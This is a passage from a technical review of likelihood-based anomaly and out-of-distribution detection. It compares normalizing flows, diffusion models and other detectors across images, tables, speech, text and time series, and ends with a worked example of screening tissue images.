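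Averaged over the training data, the gain is η‖ḡ‖², which becomes very small as training converges. The change for foreign inputs can shrink more slowly. Suppose ḡ has length 0.1, and the average gradient of the foreign inputs has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with ḡ. The training data then gain 0.01η per step and the foreign inputs gain 0.03η. If the cosine were −0.3, the foreign inputs would lose 0.03η. Late in training, detection can therefore improve or worsen considerably while the training loss barely changes.

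Published training curves show several patterns. Nalisnick and colleagues tracked the BPD of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while training Glow on CIFAR-10. SVHN had the lower BPD throughout and the gap stayed roughly constant, so they concluded that early stopping could not have prevented the failure. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that Glow already tends to assign higher likelihoods to simple images before training.

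Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) report the clearest decline in detection performance, in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. They trained a flow on an image classifier's features instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and SVHN as the out-distribution, the AUROC of the likelihood fell from 0.961 after the first epoch to 0.844 after 1,000. The likelihood of the SVHN features rose during training, even though the flow was not trained on them.

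Part of this decline may come from overfitting, since the likelihoods of training and validation images diverged. But the AUROC peaked long before the validation loss began to rise, so ordinary overfitting can't explain all of it. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss, as is usual, would have been too late to catch the peak AUROC.

A diffusion model gave the opposite result. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) studied when to trust a neural network that predicts how waves evolve. They trained the diffusion model on pairs of starting conditions and outcomes, then used it to compute the likelihood of each new starting condition together with the network's prediction. Over 500 epochs, the average likelihood rose for both the training distribution and a broader test distribution. The likelihood still became a better guide to the network's errors,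 and the results were stable over the last 100 epochs.

The support of the training distribution lay inside that of the test distribution, so this improvement occurred despite support overlap. The flagged inputs tended to have more fine detail than the training data. Assigning higher likelihood to simpler inputs helps here, as it does when a model trained on house numbers is used to detect photographs. However, Raonić and colleagues measured how likelihood relates to prediction error, not an AUROC for two sources.

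### Stopping without knowing Q

Cook and colleagues always stop training after one epoch. Applying this rule to a new dataset requires no examples of Q, although they arrived at it by observing how detection changed on test out-distributions. With features from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, the rule gave an AUROC of 0.982 for images of textures but only 0.725 for photographs of places, where a competing method reached 0.919. They report that the best number of epochs depends on the out-distribution, the flow and the classifier.

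Early stopping has a stronger justification when the training data contain unlabelled outliers. *ODIM* (2023) describes how a variational autoencoder trained on such data fits the normal examples first and memorizes the outliers later. The training distribution here is a mixture of P and Q, so even a perfect model of it would give the outliers positive density. Stopping early keeps the model from learning the outlier part of the mixture.

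Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, prove that this period exists for a simple autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. They assume that normal examples form tight clusters, that outliers are a limited share of each cluster, and that training changes only the network's first layer. Under these assumptions, from some time T₁ to a later time T₂, every normal example has a smaller reconstruction error than every outlier far enough from its cluster. The period lasts longer when the clusters are compact and similar in size, when outliers are rare, and when the initial weights already capture the clusters.

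The theorem doesn't provide a stopping time for an unlabelled dataset. Huang and colleagues propose one that uses only the losses. They divide each input's loss by the total, so that the shares u_i add up to one, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ u_i log u_i.

If four inputs have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the entropy is 1.07. If the model then memorizes the fourth input and all the losses become equal, the entropy rises to log 4, or 1.39. Low entropy is a sign that a few inputs account for most of the loss, as expected when the model has fitted the normal examples but not the outliers. Their algorithm stops training when the entropy is near its minimum. In a 300-step run on one dataset, the entropy reached its minimum and the AUROC peaked at the same step, step 49.

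The method needs outliers among the unlabelled data. If all the training data come from P, differences in loss reflect only how hard each normal example is to fit. Huang and colleagues show an autoencoder trained on clean data whose AUROC rose steadily until convergence, so stopping early would not have helped.

No stopping rule that uses only examples of P can find the best stopping time for every Q. Suppose the model N(μ, 1) starts at μ = −1 and trains on data from N(0, 1). If Q is N(2, 1), the AUROC is highest without training, at 0.919, and falls to 0.855 after full training. If Q is N(−2, 1), the AUROC is 0.5 without training and 0.855 after full training. The training data and the loss curve are identical in the two cases, so a rule based on them would stop at the same point in both. If the two Qs are equally likely, full training is better on average.

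An engineer can still choose a checkpoint by testing it on simulated faults or other datasets, if these resemble the out-of-distribution inputs that the detector will receive. If they don't, the chosen checkpoint may be worse at detecting those inputs. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, someone who used SVHN to compare epoch 100 with the final model would choose epoch 100, which detects ImageNet32 images with an AUROC of 0.589, compared with 0.700 for the final model.

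## When negative log-likelihood is a sound choice

An engineer who tests checkpoints on simulated faults has already defined an anomaly as an input from another source. The word can also mean a rare input from the same source, which Zhang and Wischik call an outlier. A hospital needs the first definition to catch recordings from a misconfigured EEG machine, and the second to select the strangest 1% of its ordinary recordings for a neurologist to review.

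### Rare inputs from the same source

Under the second definition every anomaly comes from P, so overlap is unavoidable, but it doesn't make the NLL a worse score. Let L be the set of least dense inputs, with total probability α under P, and let Q be P restricted to L. Then q equals p/α inside L and zero outside, and the distribution overlap is α. The likelihood ratio p/q equals α everywhere in L and is infinite elsewhere. A score is therefore optimal if it ranks every input in L as less normal than every input outside it, which the exact NLL does. Its AUROC is 1 − α/2, or 0.995 when α is 1%, which is the highest any score can achieve.

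Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, turn this definition into a method. The surprisal of an observation is its NLL under a model. Their anomaly score for an observation with surprisal s is

Pr(S ≥ s),

the chance that a new draw is at least as surprising. Flagging observations with a score of at most 1% gives a false positive rate of 1% on draws from the model. For a normal distribution, this is the usual two-sided test based on the number of standard deviations from the mean.

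For other distributions, a surprising value may not be extreme. Suppose half the data come from N(−4, 1) and half from N(4, 1). The mean of this mixture is 0, but the density there is about 1,500 times lower than at either peak. About 7 draws in 100,000 are at least as surprising as 0. In 500 simulations, Hyndman and Frazier added ten values near 0 to 990 draws from this mixture. Surprisals under a fitted mixture identified 87% or 96% of the ten, depending on how they estimated the tail probability. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, identified 51%. A test based on distance from the median identified none. The NLL also works here under the first definition, because the ten values came from a separate source, Q, which produces values where p is low.

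An inaccurate model can still work if it ranks observations in the same order as the true density. For data from N(0, 1), the probability of a value at least 3 away from zero is 0.0027, but a heavier-tailed model, Student's t with four degrees of freedom, gives 0.040. Hyndman and Frazier instead estimate this probability as the share of observations with a surprisal (negative log-likelihood) at least as large. Both models rank values by their distance from zero, so the share is the same under either. They recommend this method when at least ten observations should fall beyond the threshold, which requires at least 1,000 observations for a threshold of 1%. With fewer, they fit a standard extreme-value distribution to the largest surprisals.

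Counting can't correct a model that puts the observations in the wrong order, such as a model with one peak fitted to data with two peaks. Hyndman and Frazier suggest computing surprisals under two plausible models and checking whether the most surprising observations agree. This check would not have caught the failure reported in 2018, because different image models tend to assign higher likelihoods to simpler images.

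They applied the method to French death rates from 1816 to 1999, with a separate series for each sex and each age up to 85. They compared each rate with those of the surrounding 15 years and kept only anomalies that affected at least three age groups of one sex in the same year. The remaining 309 anomalies coincide with cholera outbreaks, wars and the influenza of 1918 and 1919. The rates for these years belong to the same series as the rest, so the analysis needs no out-distribution.

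Using negative log-likelihood still requires deciding what to compare an observation with. The South African cricketer Shaun Pollock ended 39 of 156 innings without being dismissed. That share is unexceptional among all batters, but a model that accounts for scoring rate and year of debut predicts only 14.1 such innings and ranks him as the most anomalous batter in the dataset.

### Tables of measurements

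Under the first definition, the NLL has performed best on tabular data, such as financial or sensor records with one column per measurement. *Why the Counterintuitive Phenomenon of Likelihood Rarely Appears in Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compares the NLL of a normalizing flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark. Each detector was trained on half of the normal records and tested on the other half and the anomalies. The table shows the flow and the four detectors closest to it in mean AUROC. DRL, ICL and NeuTraLAD are neural networks designed for anomaly detection.

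| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank among 14 | Datasets where it ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL of a flow | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 6% |
| DRL | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 9% |
| ICL | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 26% |
| NeuTraLAD | 0.8081 | 6.17 | 30% |

Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings to maximize its mean AUROC on these same datasets. All the averages are therefore somewhat optimistic, although they did this for every detector.

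A low AUROC alone does not show that likelihood has failed, because the anomalies may simply resemble the normal records. Kim and colleagues therefore define failure relative to other detectors. The flow fails on a dataset if

- more than a share β of the rivals have a higher AUROC, and
- even the closest of those rivals is ahead by more than γ.

Glow fails on CIFAR-10 against SVHN by this definition, because its AUROC is 0.064 while other methods exceed 0.90. None of the 47 tabular datasets met both conditions for any β from 8/13 to 1 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

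The second condition makes this result less reassuring than it sounds. If the flow had an AUROC of 0.30 and twelve rivals had 0.90, a thirteenth rival at 0.31 would keep the dataset from counting as a failure. The ranks are better evidence, since the flow came ninth or lower on only about three datasets.

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from images. One is that most of these datasets have fewer than 100 columns, whereas a small colour image has 3,072 values. If the coordinates are independent and simple outsiders have a higher average log-likelihood, the gap grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. In the earlier example of a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 0.95 instead of 1, the exact NLL has an AUROC of 0.002 with 3,072 coordinates and about 0.39 with 30.

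They tested this explanation by compressing images to fewer numbers and training a flow on the result.

| In-distribution | Out-distribution | AUROC, 1,024 numbers | AUROC, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

Fewer dimensions weaken the bias toward simple images in both directions. But the first two AUROCs are still below 0.5, so low dimension alone can't explain why the NLL does well on tables.

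The other explanation is that neighbouring pixels are so correlated that they are nearly redundant, while the columns of a table often measure unrelated things. Kim and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of each dataset, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, and divide it by the number of features. The ratio is about 0.003 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.42 for a table of satellite measurements and 0.81 for one of waveforms. Among the 25 tabular datasets on which the flow did not rank in the top two, the ratio was below 0.3 for 64% and below 0.5 for 84%. This would support the explanation if the ratio were usually higher on the other 22 datasets, but the breakdown does not cover those.

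For a table with a few dozen columns of different kinds, the NLL is a sensible default. The evidence is weaker for tables with thousands of correlated columns, such as genetic data, which Kim and colleagues distinguish from typical tables.

### Likelihood in a learned representation

An encoder, a network already trained on a large dataset, can make images more like tabular data by turning each one into a vector of features. A density model then learns the distribution of these vectors. By the data processing inequality, encoding can't reduce the distribution overlap between P and Q, and it increases the overlap if the encoder discards information that distinguishes them. Encoding can still improve detection, because the NLL of the features may rank the inputs better than the NLL of the pixels.

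Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a small diffusion model on the features of ImageNet photographs and used its likelihood to detect other kinds of image. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. They tested the method on four out-distributions: general photographs (OpenImage-O), textures, plants from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-O, a set chosen to be difficult. The table gives the average AUROC over these four sets for six encoders. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to a nearby training example in feature space.

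| Encoder | Training of the encoder | NLL of the features | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labelled images | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Swin | Labelled images | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| DINO | Unlabelled images | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | Labelled images | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE | Unlabelled images | 0.638 | 0.666 |

The encoder matters far more than which of the two scores is used. With the ViT encoder, the NLL had an AUROC of 0.991 for plants and 0.914 for ImageNet-O. With MAE, the AUROC for plants was 0.414, so a poor representation can make the reversal recur. Ding and colleagues suggest that the NLL does worse on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50d because their feature vectors are longer, which makes the density harder to estimate.

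The best encoder also had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than the 1,000-class dataset used as in-distribution data. It may therefore have learned features specific to some of the objects treated as out-of-distribution.

With DINOv2 features, density models that fit held-out ImageNet images better also detected out-of-distribution images better. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Gaussians fitted to ResNet-50 features. A better fit therefore does not reliably improve detection in every feature space, but it appears to help with DINOv2, which suggests that estimation error causes some of the remaining failures there.

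Features can also lose the information needed for detection. Kim and colleagues tested their flow on ten sets of image and text features, and it beat six competing neural methods on nine of them. Its AUROC was 0.953 for CIFAR-10 features, but only 0.584 for SVHN (a task within SVHN, not the comparison with CIFAR-10) and 0.501 for IMDb film reviews. The best competing methods reached 0.577 and 0.540 on these two. When every detector is close to chance, the problem is more likely to be the features than the score.

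An engineer with some labelled out-of-distribution examples can check this by training a classifier to separate the two sources from their features alone. When Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other objects, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from the largest DINOv2 model. They call the gap from 1 irreducible, which is too strong because a more flexible classifier might close some of it. In a smaller test, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. A standard distance score on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, presumably because the network never had to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A better density model could not recover information missing from those features.

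### Speech and text

Mispronunciation is a harder case because the anomaly is a small part of an otherwise ordinary recording. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used F5-TTS, a continuous flow trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings to generate speech from text. They tested it on sentences read aloud by 78 children and computed the likelihood of each speech sound given the rest of the recording.

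| Score | AUROC for mispronounced sounds |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.641 |
| Likelihood relative to a second condition | 0.668 |
| Straightness of the path from noise to speech, relative | 0.738 |
| Speech recognition method | 0.915 |

The third score relies on the fact that training encourages such flows to take straight paths between noise and data. Mispronounced sounds tend to have more crooked paths. Without the comparison to a second condition, this score had an AUROC of only 0.516.

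The flow's likelihood ranks the sounds poorly, even though the recordings contain the information needed to tell correct sounds from incorrect ones. The speech recognition method reaches 0.915, so the two groups share at most about 41% of their mass, and distribution overlap doesn't explain the weak results. Cao and colleagues suspect that the likelihood mostly measures whether a sound fits smoothly into the recording, which a mispronounced sound can also do.

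For text, NLL is usually reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, however long the text is. High perplexity is a reasonable alarm for machine logs, which follow fixed patterns, and *Good Enough to Learn* (2025) uses it to flag anomalies in the logs of vehicle control units. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) scores each simulated employee's day by the average NLL of its activity log, but cautions that a high score does not by definition mean malicious intent. The score also covers lines about the calendar and the employee's personality, so a day can stand out for reasons unrelated to the employee's actions. Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing, according to *A Perplexity and Menger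 Curvature-Based Approach for Similarity Evaluation* (2025), so a high-perplexity alarm meant to catch it would mostly flag human writing. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, instead compare the likelihoods of a text before and after fine-tuning, a ratio in which the original model stands in for Q.

### Testing the noise instead of the density

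A flow turns each input into a vector that should look like Gaussian noise. The NLL uses only the length of this vector and the volume term. Suppose an image maps to 3,072 values that alternate between +1 and −1. These values are obviously not noise, but their squared length is 3,072, exactly the average for Gaussian noise, so the pattern can't be detected from the length.

Bomatter and colleagues built a detector on this idea. If the flow is accurate, the values from an in-distribution image should behave like independent draws from N(0, 1), so one image gives a sample of 3,072 values. The detector computes two statistics from this sample. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the values are from a normal distribution. The other statistic detects repeating patterns in the vector by dividing the standard deviation of its power across frequencies by the mean power. This ratio is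 about 1 for pure noise and about 55 for the alternating vector. The detector ranks both statistics against those of held-out in-distribution images and takes the higher rank. The table compares the AUROCs of three scores from the same flow.

| In-distribution | Out-distribution | NLL | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
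| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, the noise test had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the NLL. The NLL's AUROC was perfect for several kinds of added noise but far below chance for blur and reduced contrast. The noise test's AUROC never fell below 0.60.

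The test uses information that the NLL discards, and it improves the ranking. It doesn't correct estimation error, and Bomatter and colleagues expect it to miss more out-of-distribution images when the flow is less accurate. They prove that calibration on in-distribution images controls the false positive rate even if the flow is inaccurate, but calibrating a threshold on the NLL does the same. Their flow also fails to turn large areas of constant background into proper noise, so the test wrongly flags some CIFAR-10 photographs.

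If a flow maps P to Gaussian noise, so does the same flow followed by any rotation, because rotated Gaussian noise has the same distribution. The NLL is identical for both flows, but a rotation can turn the alternating vector into one that passes both parts of the noise test. The method therefore depends on how trained networks happen to arrange the noise. In practice they preserve some of the image's layout, as shown by the checkerboard patterns that Bomatter and colleagues found in the noise of many flagged images.

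Results for time series are more mixed. In *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) trained a flow to map each observation, given the recent past, to noise around a mean that follows a simple linear rule. They then checked the noise over a window of consecutive observations with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with an expected distribution. They report a precision–recall measure that allows for slight timing errors, with 1 as a perfect score.

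| Data | NLL | Test on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series, window of 64 | 0.928 | 0.960 |
| Public benchmark, single series | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Public benchmark, several series together | 0.35 | 0.29 |

In the synthetic series, the NLL missed changes in amplitude that the test detected. But with a window of 400, the test's score fell to 0.895, below the NLL's. On the benchmark of real series, the NLL ranked seventh among published methods and the test ranked seventeenth.

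Baumgartner and colleagues explain that the NLL is better at finding isolated spikes, while the test is better at finding changes in the pattern. This matches the two definitions of an anomaly fairly well, since a spike is a rare value and a change in the pattern indicates a different source. The test also judges many observations together, which helps only if the change lasts for most of the window.

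### Flows with a constant volume term

A different proposal keeps the NLL and simplifies the flow. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, study flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere. A typical layer splits the input into two parts, leaves one unchanged, and shifts the other by an amount that depends on the first. Shifting doesn't change volumes, so the determinant in the change-of-variables formula is the same for every input, and

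NLL(x) = ‖f(x)‖²/2 + constant.

Ranking inputs by NLL is then the same as ranking them by the length of the noise vector. This connects flows to Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre. A Deep SVDD network can minimise its loss by mapping every input to the centre, but a flow can't, because shrinking space makes the determinant smaller and raises the training loss.

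Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the flows in three detectors of manufacturing defects with constant-volume versions. All three detectors work on features from pretrained networks. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation over three training runs on two collections of product photographs.

| Detector | Photographs | Original flow | Constant-volume flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFlow | MVTec AD | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.908 ± 0.011 |
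| U-Flow | MVTec AD | 0.927 ± 0.046 | 0.945 ± 0.006 |
| FastFlow | MVTec AD | 0.913 ± 0.015 | 0.910 ± 0.009 |
| CFlow | VisA | 0.825 ± 0.083 | 0.884 ± 0.009 |
| U-Flow | VisA | 0.846 ± 0.067 | 0.856 ± 0.006 |
| FastFlow | VisA | 0.880 ± 0.017 | 0.877 ± 0.006 |

This mainly improves stability, so it is a remedy for estimation error. NICE, the flow Kim and colleagues used on tabular data, also has a constant volume term, so their results may not carry over to other flows.

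Using a constant-volume flow doesn't help when the exact NLL ranks inputs poorly, because a perfect constant-volume flow would give the same NLL as any other perfect model. Nalisnick and colleagues also found in 2018 that the original reversal persisted when they restricted Glow to constant-volume transformations.

The restriction also limits which distributions a flow can fit. If the noise vector is exactly Gaussian, its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution, so the NLL of in-distribution inputs has a standard deviation of √(d/2). For d = 3,072, that is 39 nats, or less than 0.02 bits per dimension. The log-probabilities of real photographs appear to vary far more, so a constant-volume flow with Gaussian noise can't model their pixels accurately, however long it trains.

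Leaving the volume term out of an ordinary flow's score means that the score is no longer the model's NLL. *Residual-Tail-Informed Flow Matching for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this by scoring time series by the length of the noise vector alone, although the volume term of its flow can vary. In the speech experiment, a similar simplification lowered the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.545.

### A worked choice: screening tissue images

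Suppose a laboratory has many microscope images of healthy tissue and wants software to pick out patches that a pathologist should examine. The first step is to name the plausible out-distributions, such as tumour tissue, out-of-focus patches, and patches with electronic noise from a faulty camera.

Next, the laboratory should ask whether each of these could produce a valid healthy image. Severe blur or noise probably could not, but a patch from the edge of a tumour might contain so few malignant cells that it looks the same as a healthy one. Some overlap between tumour and healthy patches is therefore plausible, and no score will remove the errors it causes.

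The third consideration is the representation. Ding and colleagues tested the negative log-likelihood on this problem, with healthy patches as the in-distribution data and tumour patches as the out-of-distribution data.

| Encoder | Training images | NLL of the features | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni | Tissue | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Pathology-SSL | Tissue | 0.815 | 0.853 |
| DINO | Everyday photographs | 0.613 | 0.608 |

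For tumours, the laboratory should start with Uni. For technical faults, Uni may be the wrong choice, because an encoder that recognizes tissue well may do so partly by ignoring blur and noise. The CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that pixel NLL would catch electronic noise but score blurred patches as unusually normal, so detecting blur requires another score, such as the noise test. If the laboratory runs two detectors and lets each flag 2.5% of healthy patches, together they will flag at most 5% of them.

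The fourth step is to compare the NLL with a likelihood ratio. The laboratory could train a second density model on the features of a broad, unlabelled collection of tissue that includes tumours, and divide one density by the other. With enough labelled tumours, it could instead train a classifier to estimate the ratio directly. The comparison should use patients who were not in the training data, since patches from one patient resemble each other. The laboratory should also check whether outsiders really have the lower likelihoods. *FlowGuard* (2026), which applies a flow to network traffic, also notes that the direction of this difference needs calibrating for the particular data and model.

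With 200 independent patches of each kind and an AUROC near 0.89, the standard error is about 0.017, so a gap of 0.01, like the one between the two scores with Uni, could easily be due to chance. After choosing a score on one group of patients, the laboratory should measure that score's performance on another group.

Finally, it should report the results for each out-distribution separately. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for particle collisions, plotting a flow's scores for four classes of anomaly side by side. An average over tumours, blur and noise could look excellent because noise is easy to detect. The results also depend on the threshold. When the detector of Ding and colleagues accepted 95% of healthy patches, it missed 45% of tumour patches. Among 1,000 patches, 100 of them containing tumour, it would raise about 45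 false alarms and miss about 45 tumour patches. It could help a pathologist decide which patches to examine first, but the laboratory could not safely discard the patches that the detector accepts.
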